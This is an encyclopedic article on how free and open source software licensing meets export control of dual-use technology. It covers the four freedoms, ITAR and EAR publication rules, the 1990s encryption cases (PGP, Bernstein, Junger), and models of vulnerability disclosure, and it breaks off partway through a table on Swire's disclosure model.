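# Free software, open source and technologies with military or security uses

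## Free software, open source and dual-use technology

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to freedom, not price, so a seller may charge for a free program, and many programs that cost nothing are not free in this sense. Governments restrict the spread of technologies that an army or an attacker could use, largely through export control, which is law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad. These restrictions conflict with software sharing when somebody gives away a program that also has a military or harmful use. Encryption software caused the first large dispute, in the 1990s. Later disputes have concerned tools for breaking into computers, files for printing guns, software for drones and, most recently, open-weight models, which are AI models whose learned numbers anyone can download.

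### The four freedoms and copyleft

Richard Stallman, an American programmer, began campaigning for free software in 1983. A year later he and his supporters started to write GNU, an operating system that anyone could copy and alter. The movement's definition stands in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*. A program is free if its users have four freedoms, which the project numbers from zero:

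- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it. This requires access to the source code, the form of a program that programmers write and edit.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on copies of their own changed versions.

Around 1990 the list had three freedoms, numbered 1 to 3. The free software movement then realised that it also needed to state the freedom to run the program, which matters most in arguments about weapons. It judged this freedom more basic than the others and put it first, as number 0, to avoid renumbering them.

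The GNU Project extends freedom 0 to any kind of person or organisation, on any kind of computer, for any kind of job, with no duty to tell the developer. Neither developers nor users who pass on copies may impose their own purposes on other users. Freedom 0 does not, however, guarantee that the program will do what the user wants. The GNU Project still counts a program as free if it rejects certain inputs, because users can remove the obstacle under freedoms 1 and 3. A developer who worries about misuse can therefore build a safeguard into a free program but cannot stop anyone from deleting it.

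Copyleft uses copyright to protect these freedoms. Copyright law lets authors set the terms on which other people copy their work. A copyleft licence permits copying and modification on condition that anyone who redistributes the program adds no restrictions that would deny others the same freedoms. Stallman's GNU Project wrote the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), in the 1980s. The BSD licence, from the University of California at Berkeley, has no such condition, so a company can modify BSD code and sell the result as a closed product. The GNU Project prefers copyleft but accepts both kinds of licence as free.

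Copyleft does not prevent an army from using a program. The GNU Project holds that anyone may modify free software for private use without mentioning it, so an army that adapts a copylefted program for its own use does not have to share its changes. Copyleft also prevents people who want to keep the program out of weapons from redistributing it with a ban on military use, because the licence forbids such added restrictions.

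### How open source split from free software

Early in 1998 Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its popular web browser, and a small group of programmers and advocates met in California to decide how to use the attention this drew. The Open Source Initiative (2006), the organisation that grew out of these meetings, dates the key one to 3 February. It says those present wanted a label for the practical, business case for sharing code, distinct from the "philosophically- and politically-focused" name free software. Christine Peterson, then executive director of the Foresight Institute, a think tank for nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, proposed the term "open source". Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, dates the key meeting to 5 February. She recalls that the motive was to avoid confusing newcomers, who thought "free" referred to price,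 and that nobody in her discussions raised politics.

Stallman gives a less kind account in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, where he says that talk of ethics made some people uneasy and that the leaders of open source chose to keep quiet about it to win over business. These accounts can be reconciled. The Open Source Initiative's *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?* describes open source as "consciously a marketing programme" for an idea that was by then fifteen years old, and a marketer has reason to drop a word that misleads people about price as well as one that starts arguments about right and wrong.

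Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative in late February 1998. Perens had already drafted guidelines for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and its developers had adopted them as policy in 1997. The Initiative removed the references to Debian and published the result as the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions that a licence must meet for its software to count as open source.

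"Free software" and "open source" cover almost the same programs, but Stallman objects to the reasoning behind "open source". His movement holds that a nonfree program wrongs its users, while open source supporters see it as an inferior way of making software. An open source enthusiast would therefore want a copy of an excellent closed program, while a free software activist would refuse it. A few programs also fit only one of the terms. The licence of the Open Watcom compiler counts as open source, but Stallman does not accept it as free because it forbids private modified versions. He also distinguishes both terms from "source available", which means that people can read the code, whatever else the licence forbids. Software with a use restriction, a licence term that forbids certain uses or users, can be source available but not free or open source.

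The two camps agree on that point, and the open source side has written out the rule in more detail. Clause 5 in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) reads, "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Clause 6 bars a licence from restricting use of the program "in a specific field of endeavor", with business and genetic research as examples. The Initiative defends clause 5 as a way to get the widest range of contributors, and clause 6 as a way to stop authors from shutting out commercial users. Neither reason concerns weapons, but the clauses have no exceptions, so a licence that bans military use does not meet the definition.

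Perens (1999), in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition*, gives political reasons for not restricting who may use a program. He recalls a Berkeley licence that barred the South African police from using a program for electronic design. He calls the sentiment laudable in the time of apartheid, but after apartheid ended some people still had copies under the old terms, and every version they derived from those copies had to carry the same ban. Perens wants a program to be equally usable in an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion organisation, since such disputes "belong on the floor of Congress, not in software licenses". He also thinks licences need not forbid crime, because criminal law already does. That argument is adequate for ordinary crimes such as burglary, but it is weaker for a foreign army, which may break no law by running the program, or none that a court in the author's country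 could enforce.

Both organisations apply the same reasoning to export control. A licence may remind users that export rules exist but may not make compliance a condition. The GNU Project concedes that developers cannot override a government's restrictions, but it asks them not to write those restrictions into the licence, so that one state's rules do not bind people outside its jurisdiction.

### Dual-use technology and the two American regimes

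A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, gives the official American definition in *§ 730.3 “Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*. An item is dual-use if it has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The definition does not consider the maker's intent. Encryption, for example, uses the same mathematics to protect bank transfers and military orders.

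The United States divides export controls between two departments, as the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations) sets out in *§ 120.5 Relation to regulations of other agencies*. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items on its own Commerce Control List and, with few exceptions, anything else the ITAR do not cover. "Dual-use" is therefore only a loose description of the EAR, since they also cover purely civilian goods and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the ITAR. Whether an item under the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and which exceptions apply. Other states run comparable systems, and many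 coordinate them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from July 1996. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) lists 42 participating countries, including Russia and Ukraine.

The ITAR control know-how and software as well as hardware. "Technical data" include the blueprints and instructions needed to design, build, operate or repair a military article and, according to the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, software directly related to such an article. The State Department also treats the release of technical data to a foreigner inside the United States as a controlled event, so the rules can apply even when nothing is shipped abroad.

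Rules this broad would cover textbooks if taken literally, so both regimes contain a publication exclusion for information that is already public. The two exclusions differ, and the difference is large for software.

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt published software and technology, and they define "published" broadly. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology qualifies once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a public website. A free licence grants the permission to redistribute that the rule requires, and according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, most open source software is therefore exempt. The two exceptions are published encryption software that does not meet further conditions, and files that are ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled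 machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver.

The ITAR instead use the term "public domain", which here is unrelated to the expiry of copyright. Information is in the public domain if the public can get it through one of eight routes, including bookshops, libraries, patent offices, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at universities. The internet is not on the list, and the nearest route, public release "in any form", requires prior approval from the responsible government agency.

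The State Department and its critics disagree about how far the need for approval extends. In a proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the department wrote that nobody may make technical data public without authorisation, whether in a book, at a conference or online, and that this requirement was "not new". It added that data posted without permission remain under control, and proposed to make it a violation to pass such data on knowingly. The Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) objects that this is a Catch-22, because publication frees information from control only if the publisher had the government's consent. The wording of the regulations gives the critics some support, since it mentions approval in the seventh route but not in those for bookshops and libraries. The State Department kept that list when it reorganised the regulations in 2022, so the text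 still allows both readings.

Anyone relying on either exclusion may still need a licence to send public information to a country under embargo, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*.

### One program and everyone who downloads it

Suppose a programmer writes software that lets a small drone follow a moving object by camera, intending it for filming cyclists. She releases it under the GPL and posts the source code on a public website. By evening, a film student, a mountain rescue team, the army of an allied country, the army of a hostile one, and a gang that wants to drop explosives on its rivals all have copies. The licence gives them all the same permission. If it excluded any of them, the software would no longer qualify as free software or open source.

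Suppose a developer writes software that is on the Commerce Control List. She would need an export licence to email the unpublished code to one engineer in a hostile country. If she posts it for the whole world, it counts as "published" and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no longer apply. This looks perverse, but the rule makes sense for library books, which officials cannot take back from foreign readers. She cannot easily solve the problem through the software's terms of use. Forbidding users to pass the code to the hostile country's army would restrict its further dissemination, so on the plain wording of the rule the EAR would apply again. If the software were for a missile on the Munitions List, the State Department would expect her to ask for approval before publishing it.

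She also cannot take back the version she has released. The GNU Project requires that the freedoms be irrevocable as long as the user does nothing wrong. She can put her next version under stricter terms or take the page down, but whoever has the first version keeps it, along with the right to share it. If she had added a check to stop the drone from following people, the gang could have removed it.

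### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about dual-use software tend to mix up three questions: whether the author may restrict its use, whether the state may restrict its publication, and whether publishing it is wise. The answers can differ for the same program.

Copyright lets an author restrict how her program is used, as the Berkeley licence shows, and the only consequence is that the program is no longer free software or open source. Whether she ought to have that power is a separate question. Stallman, who has defended freedom 0 specifically against bans on military use, made the general argument against such restrictions with Bradley Kuhn, another free software campaigner. Their *Freedom or Power?* defines freedom as the ability to make decisions that affect mainly oneself, and power as the ability to make decisions that affect others more. By that test, an author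 who dictates terms to every user exercises power. The argument is strong against its target, the proprietary software business. It is weaker when the user is an army, because the decision to run a targeting program mainly affects the people on the ground and so is also an exercise of power. Somebody who wants to forbid that use can therefore accept everything Kuhn and Stallman say about freedom.

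Export law, criminal law and constitutional protections for speech determine what the state may do, whatever licence the author chooses. A free licence gives the copyright holder's permission to use the work, but it cannot waive a State Department rule. People also often assume that because the EAR exclude most published code, officials have judged that code harmless. The exclusion depends on whether the public can get the code, and for most software nobody in government has looked at what it does.

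Neither law nor licence decides for a program's author whether she should publish it, and the principles of free software do not oblige her to. Stallman argues in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that giving people a program without the four freedoms mistreats them, but keeping a program to oneself mistreats nobody. An author who does so misses an opportunity to do good, which he does not count as doing wrong. He applies the same reasoning to other works, including patterns for making useful objects on a 3D printer, which he says should carry the four freedoms when people distribute them. So the programmer in Ohio could believe in freedom 0 without exception and still decide to keep her tracking software on her own computer. Stallman offers no test for when she should keep it private.

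## Encryption source code under export control, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armies did almost all the work in the field, so the State Department's arms rules, the ITAR, put encryption devices and software on the Munitions List together with weapons. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University helped open the field to others by publishing a method by which two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping. Banks, software companies and private users came to want encryption too. The Munitions List still covered it in the early 1990s, so an American who wanted to send an email-scrambling program abroad had to apply to the State Department for a license.

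*Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit ruling and the best-known court decision on the subject, quotes a State Department official's explanation of the policy. He wrote that foreign forces had long used encryption on the battlefield and at sea, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too. If good encryption spread, he argued, American agencies would lose access to information they needed. The harm he described was the loss of intercepted messages, not damage done by the software itself.

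### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991 and gave it away with its source code. It let anybody with a personal computer encrypt email and files. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to give the government access to unscrambled messages. A friend uploaded PGP to American bulletin boards and internet newsgroups, and copies soon turned up abroad. Zimmermann had invented the first version's cipher himself, and it proved weak. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped him write version 2.0, which came out in 1992 with a stronger cipher from Switzerland.

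The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993. The Ninth Circuit noted that Zimmermann, in a statement for the Bernstein case, described himself as the target of that investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether his program's appearance on American servers counted as an export.

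Zimmermann also published PGP's source code in print. MIT Press issued it as a book in 1995, on the theory that officials would hesitate to stop a university press from selling books abroad. In 1997 his company printed the source code of version 5.0 in a dozen volumes, totalling more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released an international edition, PGP 5.0i. According to the Ninth Circuit, printed encryption source code needed no export licence under the rules of the time, while the same text on a floppy disk or CD-ROM did. The government had reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but took no action over the PGP books.

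### Snuffle and the licence demand

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked for permission before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Snuffle relied on a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output of fixed length from which nobody can feasibly work back to the input. Programmers use hash functions to check that a file has not changed, and the ITAR did not control them. A cipher like Snuffle uses one to encrypt messages. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the program runs the key and some of the recent text through the hash function to produce unpredictable output that disguises the next piece of the message. The receiver's copy computes the same output and removes the disguise.

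Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument. He thought it absurd to control encryption but not hash functions when a programmer could easily turn a hash function into an encryption system. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so nobody could encrypt anything with it until they added one.

Daniel Bernstein contacted the State Department in June 1992 to ask whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. He had described it in an academic paper, in source code, and later in English instructions that restated the code almost line by line. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. It did not say until June 1995, after he had sued, that the paper had been free of export control. It still claimed control over the English instructions, which meant that ordinary prose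 could be classed as a munition.

Bernstein filed his suit in February 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal court in San Francisco was the first to rule that source code is speech under the First Amendment, in April 1996. That December she held that the ITAR licensing scheme for encryption was unconstitutional. She rejected most of Bernstein's complaints about vague definitions but found the ITAR's exemptions for academic work too vague.

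Late in 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which applied the EAR. The EAR exempted published software, university research and software already available from foreign sources, but the department denied these exemptions to encryption. It also counted posting encryption code on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his suit. In August 1997 Patel struck down its encryption rules as well, because they treated encryption software worse than other software.

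The free software movement had a direct stake in the case because the GNU Project published its source code online for programmers around the world to improve. In *Declaration of Richard M. Stallman*, filed in July 1996, Stallman told the court that he often expressed ideas in programming languages because they were more precise, as composers use musical notation. He said that publishing on the internet was, in his experience, essentially the same as publishing on paper. He also argued that sharing code produces better software, much as open debate in science lets correct ideas win. He later criticised open source advocates for relying on this practical argument, although it suited a court that had to decide whether code communicates ideas.

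### Three findings and a dissent

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion classed the Commerce rules as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts presume such requirements unconstitutional.

The export controls burdened scientific expression. A computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. Programmers also write source code for other people to read, and cryptographers told the court that it let them state a method more exactly than English did. Colleagues could then compile the code and test whether the method was secure. Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations and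 economists' use of graphs. The government answered that source code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a machine without informing anybody. Fletcher replied that, on this reasoning, speech would lose all protection if it had even the slightest function. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

The rules also gave officials very broad discretion to refuse any export that might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and set no more specific criteria.

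Finally, the rules lacked procedural safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, requires that officials who license speech decide quickly and that courts can promptly review their decisions. The Commerce Department had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. The department had to decide appeals only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the outcome.

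Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She did not say that all software is expressive, and she took no position on object code. Her holding still allowed courts to block a publication that would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, but the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would do so.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein sometimes use source code to convey ideas, but he thought its basic purpose was to control computers. He reasoned that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. The rules also covered encryption hardware and did not cover printed articles, which suggested to him that officials were not trying to suppress ideas. He thought Bernstein might still win by showing that the rules were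 unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but he would not have let Bernstein challenge them on behalf of everyone.

The judges disagreed on whether to classify source code by how the programmers who write it use it or by how most recipients do. Nelson's description fits the typical PGP user, but that user normally runs the compiled program and never opens the source. The majority noted that the government had offered no evidence that people rarely used source code for expression. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, conceded that Nelson's view of the code's function had some validity and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

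### The opinion withdrawn

The Supreme Court never heard *Bernstein*. In June the government asked the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). The court granted one before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion in an order of 30 September, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). Because the opinion was withdrawn, Fletcher's three findings are not precedent even within the Ninth Circuit, though people still cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech.

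The larger group of judges never heard the case either. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules still hampered research. According to a report on the mailing list Politech, a government lawyer told Patel in October 2002 that the government would not enforce them against cryptographers working together at conferences. He also said the government would treat assembly language, a human-readable notation very close to machine code, as source code.

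Patel dismissed the case in 2003, but accounts differ on the date and the reason. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates her ruling to July and says that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003), a news report, says she dismissed the case on 15 October because of the government's assurances. Bernstein's own site, cr.yp.to, says the case was dismissed for lack of ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet ready for a court. In every account, the later rules survived without a ruling on their constitutionality. McCullagh reports that Patel left Bernstein free to return to court if the government seriously threatened to enforce them.

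### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs came under its encryption controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper even though it contained encryption code, but he would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled software.

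A district judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that people export encryption source code overwhelmingly to transfer its function. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but the First Amendment still protects. They said courts should consider the code's function later, when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction.

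The Sixth Circuit also said that, in that weighing, the government would need an important interest and would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". National security could outweigh the free exchange of code, but the evidence before the judges did not settle whether it did here. They sent the case back for the lower court to examine the 2000 rules.

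*Junger* is therefore better authority than *Bernstein* that source code is speech. The Sixth Circuit never withdrew its opinion, and judges have continued to cite it, for instance in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*. It is less useful to somebody who wants to publish, because the court struck down no rule and accepted that security may justify one. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit panel condemned a licensing scheme that had no real criteria or deadlines and no access to a court, but did not say whether a scheme with all of these would be constitutional. Neither court decided whether object code is speech, which matters for later disputes over gun files and model weights, because machines use these directly and people seldom read them.

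### The notice rule of 2000

The Commerce Department's new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration, the department's export office, said in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) that it had designed them partly around the "open source" approach to software, a term then two years old. Anybody could now export publicly available encryption source code without a licence or a review. The author only had to send the bureau a copy of the code or its internet address by the time of export.

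Several details made this usable for volunteer projects:

- The exception covered code that anyone could use in a commercial product without agreeing to pay a fee or royalty. An ordinary copyright licence did not count as such an agreement, so copyleft code qualified. Code that did carry a royalty went out under a separate exception with the same notice.
- The duty to notify applied to the first export only, and people who later used the code had no such duty.
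- Authors did not have to screen downloads, and they could help foreigners who were working with the code.
- The embargo on seven states, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, remained. Posting code where anyone could download it did not, however, count as knowingly sending it to them.

The bureau controlled finished products more tightly. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review, but sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* of October 2000 removed the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries. Officials still enforced the controls on products. Bernstein (2002), in *Bernstein Declaration in Opposition*, told Patel's court that they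 had announced a $95,000 fine in February 2002 for unlicensed encryption exports in 1998 and 1999.

According to McCullagh, Bernstein's lawyers objected to the notice requirement itself. Authors had to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, when they posted code online but not when they printed it.

The notification duty has since shrunk. The export office is now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its *Encryption items*, last updated in February 2025, states that publicly available encryption source code is outside the EAR, and that authors must notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". Under the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, a guide for open source projects, a project must still send an email if it invents its own cipher, but not if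 it implements a standard, publicly available method.

The government has not adopted the view that code is speech. BIS still says it controls encryption software because the software can encrypt, and expressly not because of any information it conveys, a position close to Nelson's dissent. People can publish encryption code mainly because of a regulation that the Commerce Department could amend, and only partly because of court rulings.

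### What a free licence may say about export law

Programmers in the United States had to obey these rules whatever licence they chose, but under the GNU Project's Free Software Definition, a free software licence may not impose the rules on everyone else. If a licence from 2000 had made compliance with US export law a condition of use, a programmer in Norway who passed a copy to a colleague in Cuba would have lost permission to use the program, even if Norwegian law allowed the transfer.

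The GNU Project makes a limited allowance for licences that require compliance with export rules that are trivial for free software. Such a condition does no harm for the moment, but legislators may later make the rule stricter and so render the program nonfree. This worry is realistic because the encryption rules did change, moving to another department in 1996, although they were looser by 2000. Even the mild rule that American authors must send a notice to Washington could only be a legal requirement and not a licence condition, because the GNU Project says that people who publish modified versions should not have to notify anyone in particular.

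### Did the controls fail?

People often conclude from this history that governments cannot control software and that releasing it does no harm. The first conclusion is true of source code. PGP had spread abroad soon after its release, and by 1997 volunteers could legally carry a whole program out of the country on paper.

Controls on commercial products had more effect. For years American companies sold versions with weakened encryption abroad, many of them with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French student broke a message from Netscape's browser in about eight days, after trying roughly half of them. The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, as officials wanted, but left foreign customers exposed to anyone with spare computers. The policy was still causing harm after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that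 an attacker could trick many websites into falling back on the old export-strength keys.

The public does not know how much intelligence the controls preserved. The Sixth Circuit would have required the government to show that its rules reduced a real harm, but the rules changed before any court held it to that standard in either case. The change shows that the government no longer thought the controls on source code worth defending. Its reasons were commercial as well as legal, since in the same announcement it promised American firms new sales abroad.

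The claim that release did no harm depends on features of encryption that other dual-use software may lack. Encryption is mainly defensive because it protects the user's own messages. Publishing the method does not help an attacker much, since a well-designed cipher stays secure as long as the key is secret. Publication also helps improve ciphers, as it did when outsiders found flaws in PGP's first one. The Ninth Circuit panel thought that ordinary people needed this protection for their email and credit card numbers. But release also let criminals and foreign armies hide their messages, and criminals later built ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that they can demand payment for the key.

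The mathematics was also already public. Bernstein told the court that Xerox freely exported the hash function he used, and that other researchers had published comparable ciphers in 1988, 1990 and 1993. The State Department eventually conceded that his paper could be exported. A competent foreign programmer could have used the paper to write the four pages of source code, so banning the code protected very little. A program built on years of unpublished engineering would save a foreign army much more work.

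Foreign supply mattered in a similar way. PGP 2.0 used a Swiss cipher and the work of volunteers on two other continents, so even a perfectly enforced American ban would not have kept strong encryption from a determined foreign government. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration reported that companies feared the European Union would liberalize its own encryption trade, and promised that American exporters would not be put at a disadvantage. But foreign supply is weaker evidence against the controls when the software was first released in the United States. PGP 5.0i was available from Europe because Americans had printed the code and shipped the books there.

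## Publishing security flaws and attack tools since the 1990s

Encryption software mostly protects the person who runs it. Security researchers publish flaws in other people's programs, along with tools for exploiting them, and these help attackers more directly than encryption does. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Anyone who publishes a flaw informs the people who could patch it and the people who could exploit it at the same time.

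### Kerckhoffs's principle and the disclosure of flaws

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught in Paris, published an article on military ciphers in 1883. Under what cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's designer assumes that the enemy knows how it works, so its security must depend only on the key. An army can change a key overnight, but it may need years to replace the whole system. Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers that would stay secure even if the enemy captured them, but he was not advising armies to publish them.

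The principle is harder to apply to ordinary software. A cipher is small, and its designer knows exactly which part is secret, whereas a large program contains undiscovered flaws, and its safety depends partly on nobody finding them. Free software supporters argue that open code exposes these flaws to people who will fix them. As Eric Raymond put it, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Their opponents reply that attackers can read the code too.

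Researchers who find a flaw can choose between full and coordinated disclosure. Under full disclosure, they publish all the details at once, whether or not a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the vendor privately and publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University often acts as go-between. If there is no patch, full disclosure leaves users exposed until the vendor produces one, but its supporters do not trust vendors to act on private reports.

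Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gives some reasons for this distrust in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Other vendors released patches only after television coverage. Anderson also says that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that police and intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while.

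Legal action to keep flaws secret can backfire. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws that Anderson and two colleagues, as expert witnesses, had disclosed in cash machine systems. They published the attacks in the days before the court hearing, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times, according to Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

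### Anderson's symmetry result

Anderson argued in 2002 that, under ideal conditions, open code helps attackers and defenders equally. His argument starts from how testing makes programs more reliable. Testers run a program and fix each flaw they find. The failure rate E after t hours of testing is the average number of flaws that one more hour would reveal. This rate falls as testers remove flaws, so it was at least E in every earlier hour, and the testers have found at least E × t flaws on average. They cannot have found more than N, the number of flaws the program had at the start, so E is at most N/t.

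Anderson and two colleagues had already argued that the rate also stays close to this kind of limit. Over a wide range of t, it is about K/t, where K is a constant that reflects the quality of the original code. The reason is that some flaws are obvious and others very obscure. Suppose a program has as many flaws that take 10 to 100 hours to appear as flaws that take 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on up the scale. The density of flaws with failure rate ε is then K/ε. A flaw with rate ε survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−εt). Multiplying each flaw's rate by its chance of survival and adding up over all rates gives:

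E = ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Reliability therefore improves slowly. Doubling the time between failures takes twice as much testing in total, which fits what an IBM engineer observed in mainframe software in 1985.

In this model, an attacker is a tester who does not report what he finds. After t hours of testing, he needs t/K hours on average to find a flaw. Suppose hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If testers have the source and attackers do not, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt). But if testers also work without the source, they find only as many flaws in t hours as they would in t/λ hours with it, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the source would then succeed at a rate of λK/t. An attacker without it is λ times slower, which brings the rate back to K/t.

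With K = 1, a million hours of testing and λ = 10, the formula gives these results:

| Who can read the source code | Attacker's success rate per hour | Average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 hours |
| Neither | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 hours |
| Testers only | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 hours |
| Attackers only, after a theft | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 hours |

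A vendor of closed software hopes that only its own testers can read the code. Anderson doubts that this advantage lasts. A large company may have dozens of employees testing with the source code, followed by tens of thousands of outside users testing a trial version without it. Even if λ, the factor by which lacking the source slows testing, were 100, the outsiders would soon do most of the effective testing, so the result would be close to the case where nobody has the source. Anderson does not discuss theft in his papers, but it follows from his formula that if testers never had the source and λ is 10, a thief who gets it can find flaws ten times faster than they could.

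The result holds only if a program has enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent of each other, testers find them at random, and vendors fix them immediately. Anderson never claimed that real systems meet these conditions. He compared his theorem to the economic result that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue on average. Real auctions differ greatly in revenue, and the auction theorem is useful because it directs attention to the conditions that cause the differences.

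### What breaks the symmetry

Slow patching is the most important departure from the model. Vendors delay because patches cost money to test and distribute, and customers delay because a patch can stop a critical system from working. Anderson wrote in 2005 that most network attacks used flaws for which patches already existed. Publishing such a flaw helps attackers the same day but helps defenders only after they install the patch.

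Attackers also need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Anderson gives an extreme example of a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours on average to appear. An attacker looking for any flaw will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about one in a thousand. Attackers have this advantage whether the code is open or closed, and it weakens the case for finding and publishing flaws in either.

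The security researcher Eric Rescorla took this argument further in 2004. Anderson reports that Rescorla studied databases of known flaws and found that the number left to find fell very slowly, if at all. If flaws are that numerous and unrelated, fixing one hardly makes the program safer, while publishing it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack. Disclosure could then do more harm than good. The argument is weaker if several people tend to find the same flaw, because an attacker may already know about it. It also leaves out the pressure that the threat of publication puts on vendors.

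Several other effects seem to favour open code, but they are hard to measure. Programmers may write more carefully when strangers will read their work, and users of open programs may report problems better. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. With that much more testing, Windows ought to have been far more reliable. However, volunteers rarely want to study dull components such as smart card drivers, while an enemy government might pay people to examine them.

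Obscurity can also fail suddenly. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry examined the devices that protect cash machine PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that these attacks had made the technology largely ineffective.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, asked more generally when revealing information improves security. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, begins with two slogans that cannot both be true everywhere. Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

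| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish |
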